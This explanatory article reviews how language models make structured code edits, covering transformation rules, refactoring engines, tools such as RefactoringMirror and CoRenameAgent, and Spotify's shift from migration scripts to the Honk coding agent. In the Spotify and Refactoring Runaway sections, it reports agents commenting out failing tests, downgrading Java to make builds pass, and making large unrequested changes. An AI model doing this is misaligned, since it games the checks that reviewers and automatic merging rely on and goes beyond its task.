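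At 0%, a rule contains only literal code. For the scaling bug, it would consist of the minus line and the plus line of the patch:

```
match="scaled_x_test=scaler.fit_transform(x_test)"
rewrite="scaled_x_test=scaler.transform(x_test)"
```

A rule that replaces one exact piece of text with another takes as long to read as the diff and shows less, because the diff also shows the neighbouring lines and where the change is in the file. Such a rule helps the reviewer only if exactly the same text occurs elsewhere.

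It usually didn't. To measure reuse, the researchers took the rules behind correct edits and ran them over every example in the same dataset. In 15 of GPT-5.4's 24 settings, the median rule matched once, presumably the edit it came from. The datasets explain part of this. They are mostly collections of unrelated bugs, and no rule can generalise a fix that only one place needs. Where the same calls recur, as in the library migrations, GPT-5.4's median rose to 10 with ast-grep and 12 with GritQL. Even among the single-statement Java bugs, 220 of its ast-grep rules matched at least twice and 64 matched more than 20 times. (The median of 91 in the last row is hard to credit. It comes from GritQL on a dataset of only 45 edits, and all three models have the same figure.)

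GPT-5.4's rules were long and literal, but Allain and colleagues found that spelling out the code was sometimes necessary to capture a complicated change. GPT-oss-120B wrote shorter rules with more metavariables, but they often covered only part of the edit. From a single diff, a model can't tell whether the name `scaled_x_test` is essential to the fix or arbitrary. The researchers conclude that the user often has to supply the right level of generality. They recommend having a person review and refine the rules, and splitting complex changes into smaller ones.

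### Rules that match too much

A rule with too many metavariables is worse for the reviewer than one with too few, because it may change code that nobody meant to change. Allain and colleagues compared the models with anti-unification, an older algorithm that doesn't use a language model. Anti-unification keeps what two pieces of code have in common and puts placeholders where they differ. In this study, it was applied to the old and new versions of an edit and turned every token they shared into a metavariable.

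For the scaling bug, that procedure would keep `fit_transform` and `transform`, which differ, and replace the three names that stayed the same:

```
match=":[a]=:[b].fit_transform(:[c])"
rewrite=":[a]=:[b].transform(:[c])"
```

This is short and fixes the bug, but it also breaks the training line. In the study, metavariables made up to 62% of the patterns that anti-unification produced, compared with at most 22% for GPT-5.4. The researchers call the anti-unification patterns "overly generic and unreadable" and say the patterns could match nearly any code. The outputs rarely agreed with the human edit, with a rate of 1.2% to 2.4% on Defects4J.

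This is why a high reuse score isn't necessarily a good sign. With Comby and no retrieved examples, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 793 rules that matched at least twice among the single-statement Java bugs, far more than either of the larger models. On inspection, many were far too general. The score counts matches whether or not the code needed changing. A reviewer who hears that a rule applies in 300 places should ask how many of them had the problem.

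GPT-5.4 tended to give its metavariables meaningful names, which the researchers thought made the rules much more readable, though they didn't test this on readers. It also often used a placeholder such as `$$$BODY` for the entire contents of a function, so that one rule could rewrite or remove all of it. This could make review harder, because someone reading only the rule can't see what code it would remove.

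Testing can correct some over-general rules before a reviewer sees them. *SPELL* (Ramos, Gamboa and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help projects move from one Python library to another. The model writes small programs with the old library, along with tests, and translates the programs to the new library. The system keeps the pairs in which both versions pass the same tests. Anti-unification then extracts rough rules from each pair, and an agent repairs them in up to ten rounds, for example by limiting a rule to the function where an earlier rule has just made a change. The output is a script for PolyglotPiranha, a transformation tool from Uber.

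Across nine migrations, this produced a working script for 61.6% of the examples on average. Melt, an earlier system that uses the same anti-unification algorithm without the agent, did so for 22.9%. The scripts also worked on some other programs written for the same purpose. They worked on 258 of 291 such programs when the task was to replace one JSON library with another, but only 3 of 46 when it was to replace a cryptography library.

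Ramos and colleagues then picked the most suitable script for each of 18 real projects and ran it. In ten of them, every test that had passed before still passed. In others, many tests stopped passing. In pywbem, 16 rewrites reduced the number of passing tests from 2,499 to zero, and in QuTiP, a physics library, 29 rewrites reduced it from 1,585 to 147.

The paper says that developers can review "these concise rules" before applying them, but a reviewer might well have approved the ones that did this damage. Failures typically came from incomplete migrations, in which a script correctly converted some uses of the old library but missed others that also had to change. The text of a rule doesn't show which uses it misses. In pywbem there were only 16 rewrites, so the reviewer could have read every change as well, but might still have missed the problem that running the tests exposed at once.

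### When one review can cover many changes

A rule saves the reviewer work when the same small change recurs in many places and the metavariables cover what varies between them and nothing else. In July 2007, a change to the Linux kernel came close to that ideal. Lawall and Muller (2018), in *Coccinelle*, describe how their tool of that name replaced two operations with one. The kernel's `kmalloc` function reserves a block of memory, and `memset` can then fill the block with zeros. A newer function, `kzalloc`, does both. In simplified form, the rule looks like this:

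```
@@ expression x, size, flags; @@
- x = kmalloc(size, flags);
+ x = kzalloc(size, flags);
- memset(x, 0, size);
```

The first line declares the metavariables, and the rest reads like an ordinary patch by design, since kernel developers read patches all day. The rule changed 166 calls in 146 files. A metavariable that occurs twice has to match the same code both times, so the rule applies only where the program clears exactly as much memory as it reserved. A person reading the individual changes would have to check this by comparing the two sizes 166 times.

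A transformation rule can still be wrong. Coccinelle ensures that a statement replaces a statement and an expression replaces an expression, but it doesn't check whether the new code does the right thing. Lawall and Muller warn that a wrong rule can spread bugs through a whole codebase. They reported only a few errors from the more than 450 rules they wrote that led to kernel changes, and those came from misunderstanding how the kernel works. But they had designed the tool, and a model writing rules, or a reviewer new to the notation, may not do as well.

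By early 2018, 3,325 Linux kernel commit messages included a Coccinelle rule, so a later reader can see the pattern along with its results. But developers sometimes shortened the rule for the message, which makes it a less reliable record of what ran. The kernel also includes a collection of reusable rules. Linux kernel documentation describes a command that applies all of them to the entire source tree and proposes a commit message for each rule.

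Even the `kzalloc` rule needed more than one review. One developer responded "Cool!", but the kernel's procedures required separate patches for each part's maintainers. Coccinelle had automated the edits to 146 files, but its creators still had to send the changes to the right maintainers.

Google has gone further towards reviewing the pattern once by having a single "global approver" review most mechanical changes, instead of the teams that own the code. According to Wright, this person knows the change and how it might go wrong, and uses separate pattern-based tools to approve the edits that look as expected. The approver then reads the few unusual edits by hand, which are usually the result of merge conflicts or faulty tools. This is better than the random sampling in the calculation above, because the approver reads the edits most likely to be wrong. Wright explains that Google didn't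 rely on the owners because they had come to trust the engineers behind such changes and often gave the changes only a cursory look.

A tool can look for the pattern, and for oddities, in a finished diff without a rule from the model, even if the model edited the code directly. LSDiff, the system in *Discovering and Representing Systematic Code Changes*, infers logical rules that summarise a set of changes and lists the exceptions to them. Critics, the tool in *Interactive Code Review for Systematic Changes* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2015), lets the reviewer select one change in a diff and generalise it step by step into a template, which it then matches against other code. Tools like these give reviewers of direct edits some of the compression that a rule provides. But the reviewer has to trust the summary, and a model that writes 1,000 edits one by one can vary them in more ways than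 a rule can.

Reviewing a shared pattern once may not be enough when each team decides what goes into its own repository. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns to modernise old code. In one, a model copied the settings from each C++ build file into a structured form, and fixed templates turned those settings into the new file. If a template had a bug, the central team could fix it once for every repository. In the other campaign, which changed how Python programs were packaged, the model wrote the changes itself.

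| Campaign | Pull requests | Merged | Rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ build files, written by templates | 2,039 | 34.2% | 8.1% | 57.7% |
| Python packaging, written by the model | 294 | 10.5% | 21.8% | 67.7% |

The templates may not explain the higher merge rate, because the campaigns differed in other ways. The C++ projects were more alike, their campaign started earlier, and it had an engineer helping part-time with reviews. Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the difference to testing. The pipeline had already compiled each C++ project and run its unit tests, so the reviewer was mostly looking at a build file known to work. The Python changes had passed only basic checks, so a team that accepted one had to deploy it to find out whether it worked. In both campaigns, most pull requests got no decision, and the central team could produce them much faster than the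 owners could handle them.

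## Can a trusted tool carry out the edits that a model proposes?

One weakness of the transformation rules in SPELL and similar systems is that nobody has used them before. Code editors already include operations that many programmers have relied on for years, such as Rename, Extract Method (which moves some statements into a new method) and Inline Variable (which replaces a variable with the expression it stands for). The part of the editor that performs these operations is called a refactoring engine. A model can choose the operation and its parameters, such as which method to rename and what to call it, and the engine then makes the edit.

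The engine first checks preconditions, which are meant to ensure that the operation leaves the program's behaviour the same. Before it renames a variable, it checks that the new name won't hide another variable. If a check fails, it returns an error and changes nothing. Otherwise it updates every reference to the variable. A guarantee that behaviour stays the same is stronger than CodeStruct's check that an edited file still parses. If it holds, the reviewer of a rename across 40 files only has to judge whether the new name is better. But much of a programmer's work is meant to change behaviour, such as fixing the scaling bug or adding a feature, and the guarantee can't cover it.

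### Keeping the refactorings and discarding the rest

The model doesn't need access to the engine. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring*, let models rewrite code freely and picked out the refactorings afterwards. They collected 180 refactorings by developers from 20 Java projects, reversed each one by hand, and asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro to redo it. Of the solutions returned, 13 of GPT-4's 176 (7.4%) and 9 of Gemini's 137 (6.6%) were unsafe. Of these 22, 18 changed what the program did and 4 had syntax errors. Only four solutions failed the team's 102 unit tests, so developers had to find most of the faults by reading the code.

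One of the unsafe solutions came from JGit, a version of Git written in Java. The prompt asked GPT-4 to inline a variable, which it did correctly. It also shortened a nearby passage that the prompt hadn't mentioned. In simplified form, the original passage was:

```
if (start != null) {
    Ref base = repo.findRef(start);
    if (base != null) name = base.getName();
}
```

GPT-4 replaced it with:

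```
name = start != null ? repo.findRef(start).getName() : null;
```

If `findRef` finds nothing, it returns null. The original code checks for that, but the new line calls `getName` on the null value and the program stops with an error. The new version looks tidier, and a reviewer who expected only an inlined variable could easily miss that the check is gone.

The team's tool, RefactoringMirror, is designed to remove such changes. A detection program called ReExtractor compares the original code with the model's version and lists the refactorings it recognises. For each type of refactoring, a separate algorithm then works out the parameters, such as where a new variable belongs and which expressions it replaces. Finally, IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used code editor, applies those refactorings to the original code, leaving out everything else the model changed.

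Liu and colleagues ran RefactoringMirror on the 22 unsafe solutions, and three experts found no bugs in the results. The paper is inconsistent about how many of the 35 refactorings the tool reapplied. It first reports 33 (94.3%), but then says that ReExtractor detected 33 and IntelliJ reapplied 32 of those. The second count is more detailed and probably right, which would make the rate 91.4%.

ReExtractor missed two refactorings. The third changed an `if` statement to the compact `? :` form, for which IntelliJ had no operation. GPT-4 made that kind of change in JGit, so this refactoring may well have been the bug. In that case, the tool removed the bug because IntelliJ lacked the operation, and no precondition check was involved.

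RefactoringMirror discards whatever the engine can't perform, which is safe but also loses good changes, such as when the model fixes a real bug along the way. Liu and colleagues suggest also showing users the model's version so they can recover these changes. They tested the tool only on the unsafe solutions, so there is no figure for how much it would discard from the other 291.

### How safe are models' own refactorings now?

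GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are old models. *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models* (Martinez, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies published up to September 2025 and concluded that models often produced faulty code and struggled with complex refactorings. Researchers still find unsafe changes in more recent experiments, although they measure safety in different ways.

Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) had five model configurations refactor 150 files from 15 Java projects in *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*. Of the 1,455 complete results, 106 (7.3%) broke at least one detected caller, meaning code elsewhere that uses the refactored file. An automated indicator flagged 290 (19.9%) for a possible change in behaviour. A screening rule that looks for changes to such things as public methods and dependencies labelled 93.8% of the results high risk, but this label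 doesn't mean that the code failed. Only 65 results had conclusive tests, and 60 of those passed, including 50 with the high-risk label.

*RefactorAssist* (Cordeiro, Noei and Zou, 2026) tested four models. GPT-4o, an old model, did best, and 80.8% of its refactorings passed the projects' unit tests. Incorrect or inconsistent renaming accounted for 15.3% of failures, and an engine's Rename operation should prevent nearly all of those. Added functionality or variables accounted for another 13.7%, and RefactoringMirror would discard many of those additions.

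Faulty refactorings can also be repaired without an engine. Cordeiro and colleagues took refactorings by StarCoder2, an older open model, and applied automatic fixes for problems such as missing imports and unbalanced brackets. A model then used the test results to repair the remaining failures in up to ten rounds. The pass rate rose from 68.4% to 93.4%. But tests can miss faults. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 3,538 model refactorings in which differential fuzzing found changes in behaviour that existing tests had missed. Differential fuzzing runs the old and new code on many generated inputs and compares the results.

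Models also refactor code when nobody has asked them to. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,691 patches that agents wrote to fix bugs or add features in Java projects. Of these, 21.4% contained refactorings, compared with 36.7% of the patches people wrote for the same issues. Although the agents refactored less often than people, some changed far more code than the task required. In one real project, an agent asked to delete three lines of unused code produced 16,881 lines of structural changes across 89 files.

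RefactoringMirror would make this worse, because it keeps the refactorings and discards the fix. Tian and colleagues instead had a model judge which refactorings in a patch were unnecessary or unsafe, and then remove or repair them. The share of patches that compiled rose from 19.3% to 38.3%, and 2.8% of the previously unresolved patches passed all tests.

### Letting the model choose only the parameters

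A stricter approach never lets the model write code. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering LLMs*, used it to produce training examples for a company's coding model. For a rename, the model GLM 5.3 sees the old name and the code around it, and may propose only a new name. Fixed filters reject names that are unchanged, that Python doesn't allow, or that break its naming conventions. PyCharm, a Python editor, then performs the rename. Afterwards, the system checks for references that still use the old name and reruns the project's tests.

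This produced 5,704 examples from 306 projects, and 96.4% of them were renames. The changes were typically small, with a median of eight changed lines in two files. The team limited the system to seven operations that existing tools could perform and its own checks could verify.

GLM 5.3 passed all the checks on 85.7% of the same tasks when it edited the code directly. The comparison favours the engine, because the team had kept only tasks on which the engine succeeded, and the model had to find the code from a brief request. Even so, a strong open model could do most of these simple refactorings on its own. Models have more trouble with harder operations. GPT-5.2 solved 62% of tasks on RefactorBench, a test of refactorings that span several files, but it failed every task that involved splitting a class in two, which isn't one of the seven operations.

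*Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) applies the same restriction to a task in which choosing the parameters is hard. A developer who renames one thing often has to rename related things too. In Apache Flink, a data-processing system, a developer changed "join hint" to "query hint" in 24 names across 39 files, but left public methods such as `getAllJoinHints` alone. An editor's Rename command handles one name at a time and can't identify related names.

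The team's system, CoRenameAgent, starts from the developer's first rename. A model writes down the pattern, here "join" to "query", and proposes other renames that fit it. The developer accepts or rejects each proposal. If the developer rejects the renaming of a public method, the model adds an exception for public methods and applies it in later files. IntelliJ carries out the accepted renames after checking that they don't hide another variable or change which method a call reaches. In the Flink case, the system got 19 of the 24 names right.

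None of CoRenameAgent's renames caused compilation errors or changed behaviour. When GPT-4o-mini edited the code directly, between 45% and 92% of the files it changed failed to compile, depending on the project. Choosing the right names was much harder, as a benchmark of 157 sets of recent renames by developers shows:

| System | Model | Proposed renames that were right | Needed renames found |
|---|---|---|---|
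| Single prompt | GPT-5 | 60% | 22% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 73% |
| OpenCode | o4-mini | 10% | 43% |
| CoRenameAgent | o4-mini | 45% | 53% |

A rename counted as right if the developers had made it in the same commit. CoRenameAgent had an advantage over the other systems because only it had a simulated developer to reject its wrong proposals. The 45% describes what the system proposed, not the final code, so a real developer would have had to reject more than half of its proposals. Access to a safe tool doesn't solve this either. When the team gave Claude Code a rename tool and ran it on ten other sets from Flink, only 21% of its renames were right.

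In a separate trial, 20 graduate students used CoRenameAgent on their own projects for a week and accepted 91% of its proposals. They spent an average of three and a half minutes per session reviewing about eight proposals. The gap between 91% and 45% may be partly because the benchmark counts a sensible rename as wrong if the developers made it in a later commit. The students' projects may also have been simpler. The students may have approved proposals too readily, so the acceptance rate doesn't show that the renames were right.

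The engine's guarantee also doesn't cover the system's choice of what to rename. If the model gives the wrong line number and several variables have the same name, CoRenameAgent picks the nearest match. IntelliJ could then rename the wrong variable without breaking anything, and the developer's approval is the only protection against that.

### When the engine is wrong

Refactoring engines have bugs too. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, collected 226 real bugs reported in IntelliJ, Eclipse and NetBeans between 2005 and 2024. In 185 cases the refactored program didn't compile, so a developer would notice at once. In the other 41 it compiled but behaved differently from the original.

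One of these bugs involved IntelliJ's Extract Method. The original code printed `x[0]`, the first item of a list, if a condition `c` was true, and otherwise printed "ok". IntelliJ moved the whole `if` statement into a new method `g` and replaced it with this call:

```
g(c, x[0]);
```

Java evaluates a method's arguments before it runs the method. With an empty list and a false condition, the original program printed "ok", but the new one crashed when it tried to read an item that didn't exist. According to Gheyi and colleagues, even experienced IntelliJ developers didn't understand the problem from the first bug report. A reviewer who had decided to trust the engine probably wouldn't look for it.

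Nobody has a complete list of preconditions for a language as complicated as Java, so engines check only some of them. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, a 2026 study of Python refactoring tools, cites earlier work showing that the problem is harder in dynamic languages, where the method a call reaches may not be determined until the program runs. Ebrahimi and colleagues were therefore sensible to rerun the tests after PyCharm made a change.

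The 226 bugs show that a team should keep its other checks, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody counted the refactorings that went well. One of those checks can be a model that compares the program before and after the refactoring. GPT-5.4 correctly identified the fault in 93.8% of the cases this way, and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, did so in 80.5%. But every case was faulty, so these figures don't show how often the models would flag a correct refactoring as faulty.

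### Safe changes that nobody needed

An engine that works perfectly will still carry out a useless request. Liu and colleagues give the example of renaming a method to `m`, which breaks nothing but makes the code harder to read. Their ratings suggest that poor choices are much more common than unsafe ones, at least for renames. They asked GPT-4 for 80 renames. Three had bugs, while experts considered 41 of the new names worse than the ones the developers had chosen. An engine could have prevented the three bugs but not the 41 poor choices. Some of those 41 names may still have been better than the ones they replaced.

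Agents also have trouble deciding what to refactor. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) found that they were good at refactorings specified in detail, but when told only which area of the code to improve, they often missed the improvements that human developers had made there. Results improved when the agent proposed a refactoring before implementing it. This would also help reviewers, who could reject a pointless proposal before there was a diff to read.

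Automatic quality scores can filter out some useless changes. Ebrahimi and colleagues had Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, refactor five projects, and kept a change only if the tests passed and a maintainability score went up. The agent made 93 acceptable changes in about 99 hours for $1,500. In the largest project, 19 accepted changes costing $268 raised the score from 8.89 to 8.99 out of 10. A maintainer might still reasonably decide that such a small gain didn't justify the time needed to review the changes.

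### Writing edits to a map instead of its code

Edits that do change behaviour need a vocabulary of their own, like the one in the map-making system of Ziegler and colleagues. The system, cartokit, has a visual editor with menus and sliders, and it generates the JavaScript for the map. Each click produces a small structured edit, and GPT-5 produces the same kinds of edit from requests typed into a prompt box. The earlier example of colouring precincts by vote share might become, in simplified notation:

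```
setChannel('election_2024', 'layer-type', 'Choropleth')
setChannel('election_2024', 'fill-attribute', 'pct_dem_lead')
setChannel('election_2024', 'fill-method', 'Equal Interval')
setChannel('election_2024', 'fill-scheme', 'schemeRdBu')
```

These lines choose a shaded map, the column of data to show, how to group its values, and a red-and-blue colour scheme. The software restricts GPT-5's output to valid edits, so a colour must be a proper colour code, and a layer or column must exist. If GPT-5 can't express a request in these terms, it returns an edit named "unknown". The system then updates the code and the map together, and the researchers proved that the two always match.

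Eighteen people tried to reproduce published maps with three tools. Two-thirds were professional data journalists, and half had little experience of JavaScript.

| Tool | Finished the map | Median time | Reported workload (0–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cartokit, menus only | 18 of 18 | 5 min 17 s | 4.3 |
| cartokit, menus and prompts | 18 of 18 | 7 min 11 s | 4.9 |
| GitHub Copilot with GPT-5 | 9 of 18 | over 30 min | 10.0 |

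When participants asked Copilot for one improvement, it sometimes undid an earlier one. One participant asked it to colour power plants by category, and the new code did so but no longer sized them by capacity. More than half the participants reached a point where Copilot's code showed nothing, and beginners then had little idea what to ask for next. They couldn't get stuck this way in cartokit, because every edit leads to a working map.

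The table gives little evidence of how well a model writes structured edits, though. When participants had both menus and prompts, they made only 6.1% of their edits through prompts, and they did at least as well without prompts. The study had no condition where people made cartokit's edits through prompts alone. All 18 participants had used graphical mapping or drawing software before, which probably made the menus easier for them.

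Copilot's results are also out of date. In July 2026 the researchers gave the three map tasks to Claude Code, running Opus 4.8. It finished two without help and the third after two further prompts, taking about 7 to 21 minutes on each.

Participants mostly used prompts for repetitive work, such as copying the style of one layer to another. Some also asked for things the menus didn't offer, including combining data from different layers or showing two variables at once, but the edit language had no operations for these. Many participants stopped using prompts after one or two failures.

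The menus helped people check what GPT-5 had done. One participant asked for groups in steps of 0.25, looked at the menu, and saw that GPT-5 had chosen "Equal Interval" instead. Another saw that a copied style didn't quite match and corrected three settings by hand. Both were checking a few named settings, which is much easier than reading several hundred lines of JavaScript.

Even so, one participant, an experienced programmer, missed a mistake. The participant asked for a map shaded by `pct_dem_lead`, but GPT-5 used `votes_total`. The software accepted the edit because both columns exist, and the new map looked plausible.

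## What changed when Spotify let agents edit code instead of running scripts?

Most of the systems described so far replace free editing with something more restricted, but Spotify did the reverse. For years its engineers made bulk changes with transformation scripts, and in 2025 they began giving the harder ones to a coding agent that edits files directly. Most of the surrounding process stayed the same, so this case is closer to a before-and-after comparison than most industrial accounts are.

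### Half of all pull requests

Spotify's code sits in thousands of Git repositories, each maintained by its own team, so new releases used to spread slowly. A new version of the framework behind most of its backend services took about 200 days to reach 70% of them. In 2021 the company began investing in Fleet Management, which makes the team that releases a library responsible for updating the code that uses it. An engineer writes a transformation and lists the target repositories. A system called Fleetshift then copies each repository, runs the transformation and opens a pull request. With Fleet Management, a new framework version reached 70% of those services in less than seven days.

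According to Spotify, Fleetshift accepts any program that can be packaged with everything it needs to run in a Docker image. Some of these programs edit syntax trees with tools such as OpenRewrite, while others are shell scripts that search and replace text. An engineer can preview the diffs for every target and run the repositories' tests before opening any pull requests. But Fleetshift doesn't limit what a script may change, so these are structured edits only in a loose sense.

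A team with a few dozen repositories could leave an automated pull request waiting for weeks or months, so Spotify built a service that merges such requests without a human reviewer. The author of the change, not the owner of the code, decides whether to use it. The service merges a change only if it passes the repository's tests, and only during the owning team's working hours. Another service monitors deployments after the merge and alerts the author if too many fail. For riskier updates, the author can divide the repositories into groups, and Fleetshift moves to the next group only after enough deployments in the previous one have succeeded. Teams can opt out, but they had done so for only about 50 of the thousands of repositories.

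In 2022 Fleetshift opened more than 270,000 pull requests. It merged 77% of them automatically, and people merged another 11%. The merged pull requests changed 4.2 million lines, or about 17 lines each. Since mid-2024 the system has produced around half of all pull requests at the company, according to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later*. By June 2026 more than 2.5 million of its pull requests had been merged, and Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that the "vast majority" were merged automatically.

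### Where the scripts stopped working

Scripts worked well for raising a library's version number, updating a configuration file or replacing an outdated method call. Harder changes required someone who could write syntax-tree transformations, and few teams had such a person with time to spare. Even a script for a simple change could become long. The one mentioned earlier, which updates the libraries listed in `pom.xml`, the Maven build file for Java projects, grew to 20,000 lines because it had to handle all the special cases.

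Scripts could migrate about 70% of Spotify's components in under a week, but the other 30% had too many edge cases, according to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026*, a report on a talk by the Spotify engineers Jo Kelly-Fenton and Aleksandar Mitic. Those migrations stayed unfinished, which made the codebase more varied and presumably gave the next script more cases to handle.

### A prompt in place of the script

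In early 2025, Spotify's engineers replaced the script with a prompt. They kept the rest of Fleet Management the same, including how it chooses repositories, opens pull requests and gets them reviewed and merged. The agent that carries out the prompt is called Honk.

In an early version of Spotify's agent, the user listed the relevant files and a model edited them for up to ten turns. It could change a setting or a single line, but on changes across several files it often ran out of turns or forgot the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did better, and by November 2025 Spotify had used it for about 50 migrations. By then, teams had merged more than 1,500 of the agents' pull requests, including upgrades to libraries whose new versions broke existing code. Spotify estimates that the agents saved 60–90% of the time needed to write the changes by hand. The estimate doesn't compare agents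 with scripts, which may well be faster for simple changes.

For a reviewer, the prompt replaced the script as the single text behind many changes. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) recommends long, fixed prompts that engineers can test and keep under version control. A good prompt includes examples, describes the desired result and states when to do nothing, because an agent may otherwise attempt a change that a repository's version of Java doesn't support. Scripts need such conditions too, and their text determines what they will do to a given file. A prompt records only what somebody asked for, so an agent could treat the same code differently in two repositories. Spotify's engineers also admitted to "flying mostly by intuition", since they had no structured way to learn which prompts worked best.

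### Edits that nobody asked for

Spotify worried most about changes that pass every test but are still wrong, because reviewers struggle to spot them in a migration across thousands of components. A later part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes agents that refactored code or disabled unreliable tests without being prompted to. According to InfoQ, some agents commented out failing tests or moved a project back to an older version of Java to make the build pass. These shortcuts are especially damaging here because automatic merging depends on the tests, and a passing result means little if the agent can disable tests. A script would disable tests only if an engineer had written it to do so.

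The engineers responded with verifiers, programs that format, build and test the code. The system picks the right ones for each repository. For example, a `pom.xml` file in the root folder activates the Maven verifier. The agent can run the verifiers as it works and gets back a short list of errors. If any verifier fails at the end, the system doesn't open a pull request.

Verifiers can't detect an unrequested refactoring that works, so Spotify also had a second model compare each diff with the prompt. Over thousands of sessions, this judge vetoed about a quarter of them, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent then corrected itself about half the time, so roughly one session in eight stayed blocked.

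The quarter isn't an error rate, because Spotify hadn't tested how often the judge was right. The team later found the judge too rigid because it blocked valid changes. As the models improved, the team removed it and relied on verification steps in the prompts, which Kelly-Fenton and Mitic said were sufficient. InfoQ's report of the talk doesn't give the number of out-of-scope edits before or after the removal, so it is hard to know how many the judge had been catching.

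In one migration, Spotify wanted to retire two datasets that about 1,800 data pipelines read directly. The pipelines used three frameworks, and repositories for two of these rarely had unit tests, so Honk couldn't check its own work. The teams that owned the pipelines had to test the changes by hand before merging them. Honk also had to guess which old field corresponded to which new one, and often guessed wrong until the engineers added tables of the correct mappings. They prompted it to leave a field unchanged where the choice needed human judgement, and to add a comment linking to a guide.

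Those tables restored some of the structure that was lost when the agent replaced the script. A reviewer could check the mapping once and then look for places where Honk had departed from it. The engineers gave up on the third framework, Scio, because teams used it in too many different ways for one prompt to cover. According to another of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* reports, they still rolled out 240 pull requests and estimated that the project had saved ten weeks of engineering work.

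### More changes than reviewers could handle

By the time of the London talk, Honk was producing 1,000 merged pull requests every ten days. Six months earlier, the same number had taken three months. The speakers said review had replaced writing code as the bottleneck. Honk was only part of the cause, because engineers using AI tools were also opening pull requests 76% more often.

At 1,000 merged pull requests every ten days, Honk would still produce only about 36,500 a year, less than a sixth of the 241,000 that Fleetshift's scripts produced in 2022. But the scripts put less strain on reviewers, who never saw most of the scripts' changes.

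Spotify's remedies included closing stale pull requests, building an inbox that puts the important ones first, and letting the engineer in charge of a migration approve its changes. That engineer's role is much like that of Google's global approver, but approving edits by pattern works less well when an agent writes them, because correct edits can differ from each other. The speakers put the most weight on making the codebase more uniform, which would simplify prompts and review. Spotify found that its agents do measurably worse in its more fragmented codebases. Standardising the code is another way to make changes predictable without restricting how the agent writes them.

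In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* (September 2026), Singer wrote that four problems had tested the company's quality and reliability at once. Singer blamed the pace of change and said that "AI slop" wasn't one of the problems. Singer is Spotify's head of technology and platforms, so this assessment isn't independent. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company responded by revising its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity.

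### Did structure earn the trust?

Spotify merges most script-made changes without human review, while agent-made changes wait for a reviewer. The scripts got the easy work, which is the main reason this difference doesn't show that people trust scripts for being more structured. The first change that Spotify merged automatically updated a single line of `pom.xml`. If an agent had edited that line and the tests had passed, a reviewer would have had just as little to do. Spotify keeps this division of work in the version of Fleetshift that it sells, advising customers to switch to "agentic mode" for complex migrations such as converting JavaScript to TypeScript.

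The safeguards behind automatic merging, which are tests, deployment monitoring and gradual rollout, would also work the same way on an agent's edit as on a script's, as long as the agent hadn't weakened the tests. Corchero and colleagues likewise credited testing for much of the gap in merge rates at Bloomberg.

A 20,000-line script is also hard to audit. Teams that accept its pull requests probably rely on its track record and on alerts about failed deployments rather than on understanding its code.

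The scripts may deserve some of the trust. When the same script makes the same update everywhere, success in the first group of repositories is good evidence about the next group. If the update fails, the author can correct the script and run it again. An agent writes each change separately, so good results in 50 repositories don't rule out a strange one in the next. Gradual rollout should therefore protect less against an agent's mistakes than against a script's, though Spotify hasn't published figures to test this. A proper comparison would give the same migration to a script and to an agent, apply the same tests and merging rules, and count the hours of review and the failures that followed.

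### Splitting the work between scripts and models

Slack also used both approaches on one migration. In 2024 it had more than 15,000 tests to move from Enzyme, a library for testing web interfaces, to React Testing Library. *Balancing Old Tricks with New Feats* reports that a syntax-tree script converted 45% of the code in a selection of files. The script had to cover 65 Enzyme methods, and some conversions depended on what the page contained when it ran, which the script had no access to. Claude 2.1, by now a very old model, converted 40–60% on its own.

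Slack's engineers then ran the script before the model. The script converted the simple cases and left comments on the others, and the model received the partly converted file along with the original and the page's contents. On nine files, this raised the share of correctly converted code to 80%. But in a larger set of 338 files, only about 500 of roughly 2,300 test cases converted, ran and passed. People checked the code before merging it.

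This arrangement helped the model more than the reviewer. The model returned the whole file, so it could alter lines that the script had already converted correctly, despite an instruction in the prompt to change nothing else. Committing the script's output separately would have let reviewers skim the mechanical changes and concentrate on the rest.

Airbnb moved nearly 3,500 test files between the same two libraries. Its engineers found that retrying a conversion until it worked was more effective than improving the prompt, according to InfoQ's *How Airbnb Used LLMs to Accelerate Test Migration* (2025). A passing test is weaker evidence than usual in a migration like this, because the edited files are the tests, and a test that no longer checks anything will also pass.

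Google divided the work in a way that makes changes easier to review. Google Ads had to change many identification numbers from 32 to 64 bits. Program-analysis tools traced each number through the entire codebase and filtered out false matches. A model then made the edits, and the system kept only changes that passed the unit tests. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) reports that the engineers estimated a 50% saving in time. Reviewers can check the list of places to edit separately from the new code. If the list misses a place, engineers can correct the search and run it again.

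### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory errors kept causing leaks and crashes. In May 2026, Sumner had Claude rewrite it in Rust, whose compiler rejects many of those errors. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines and that the merged change added just over a million. The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at normal prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model it hadn't yet released.

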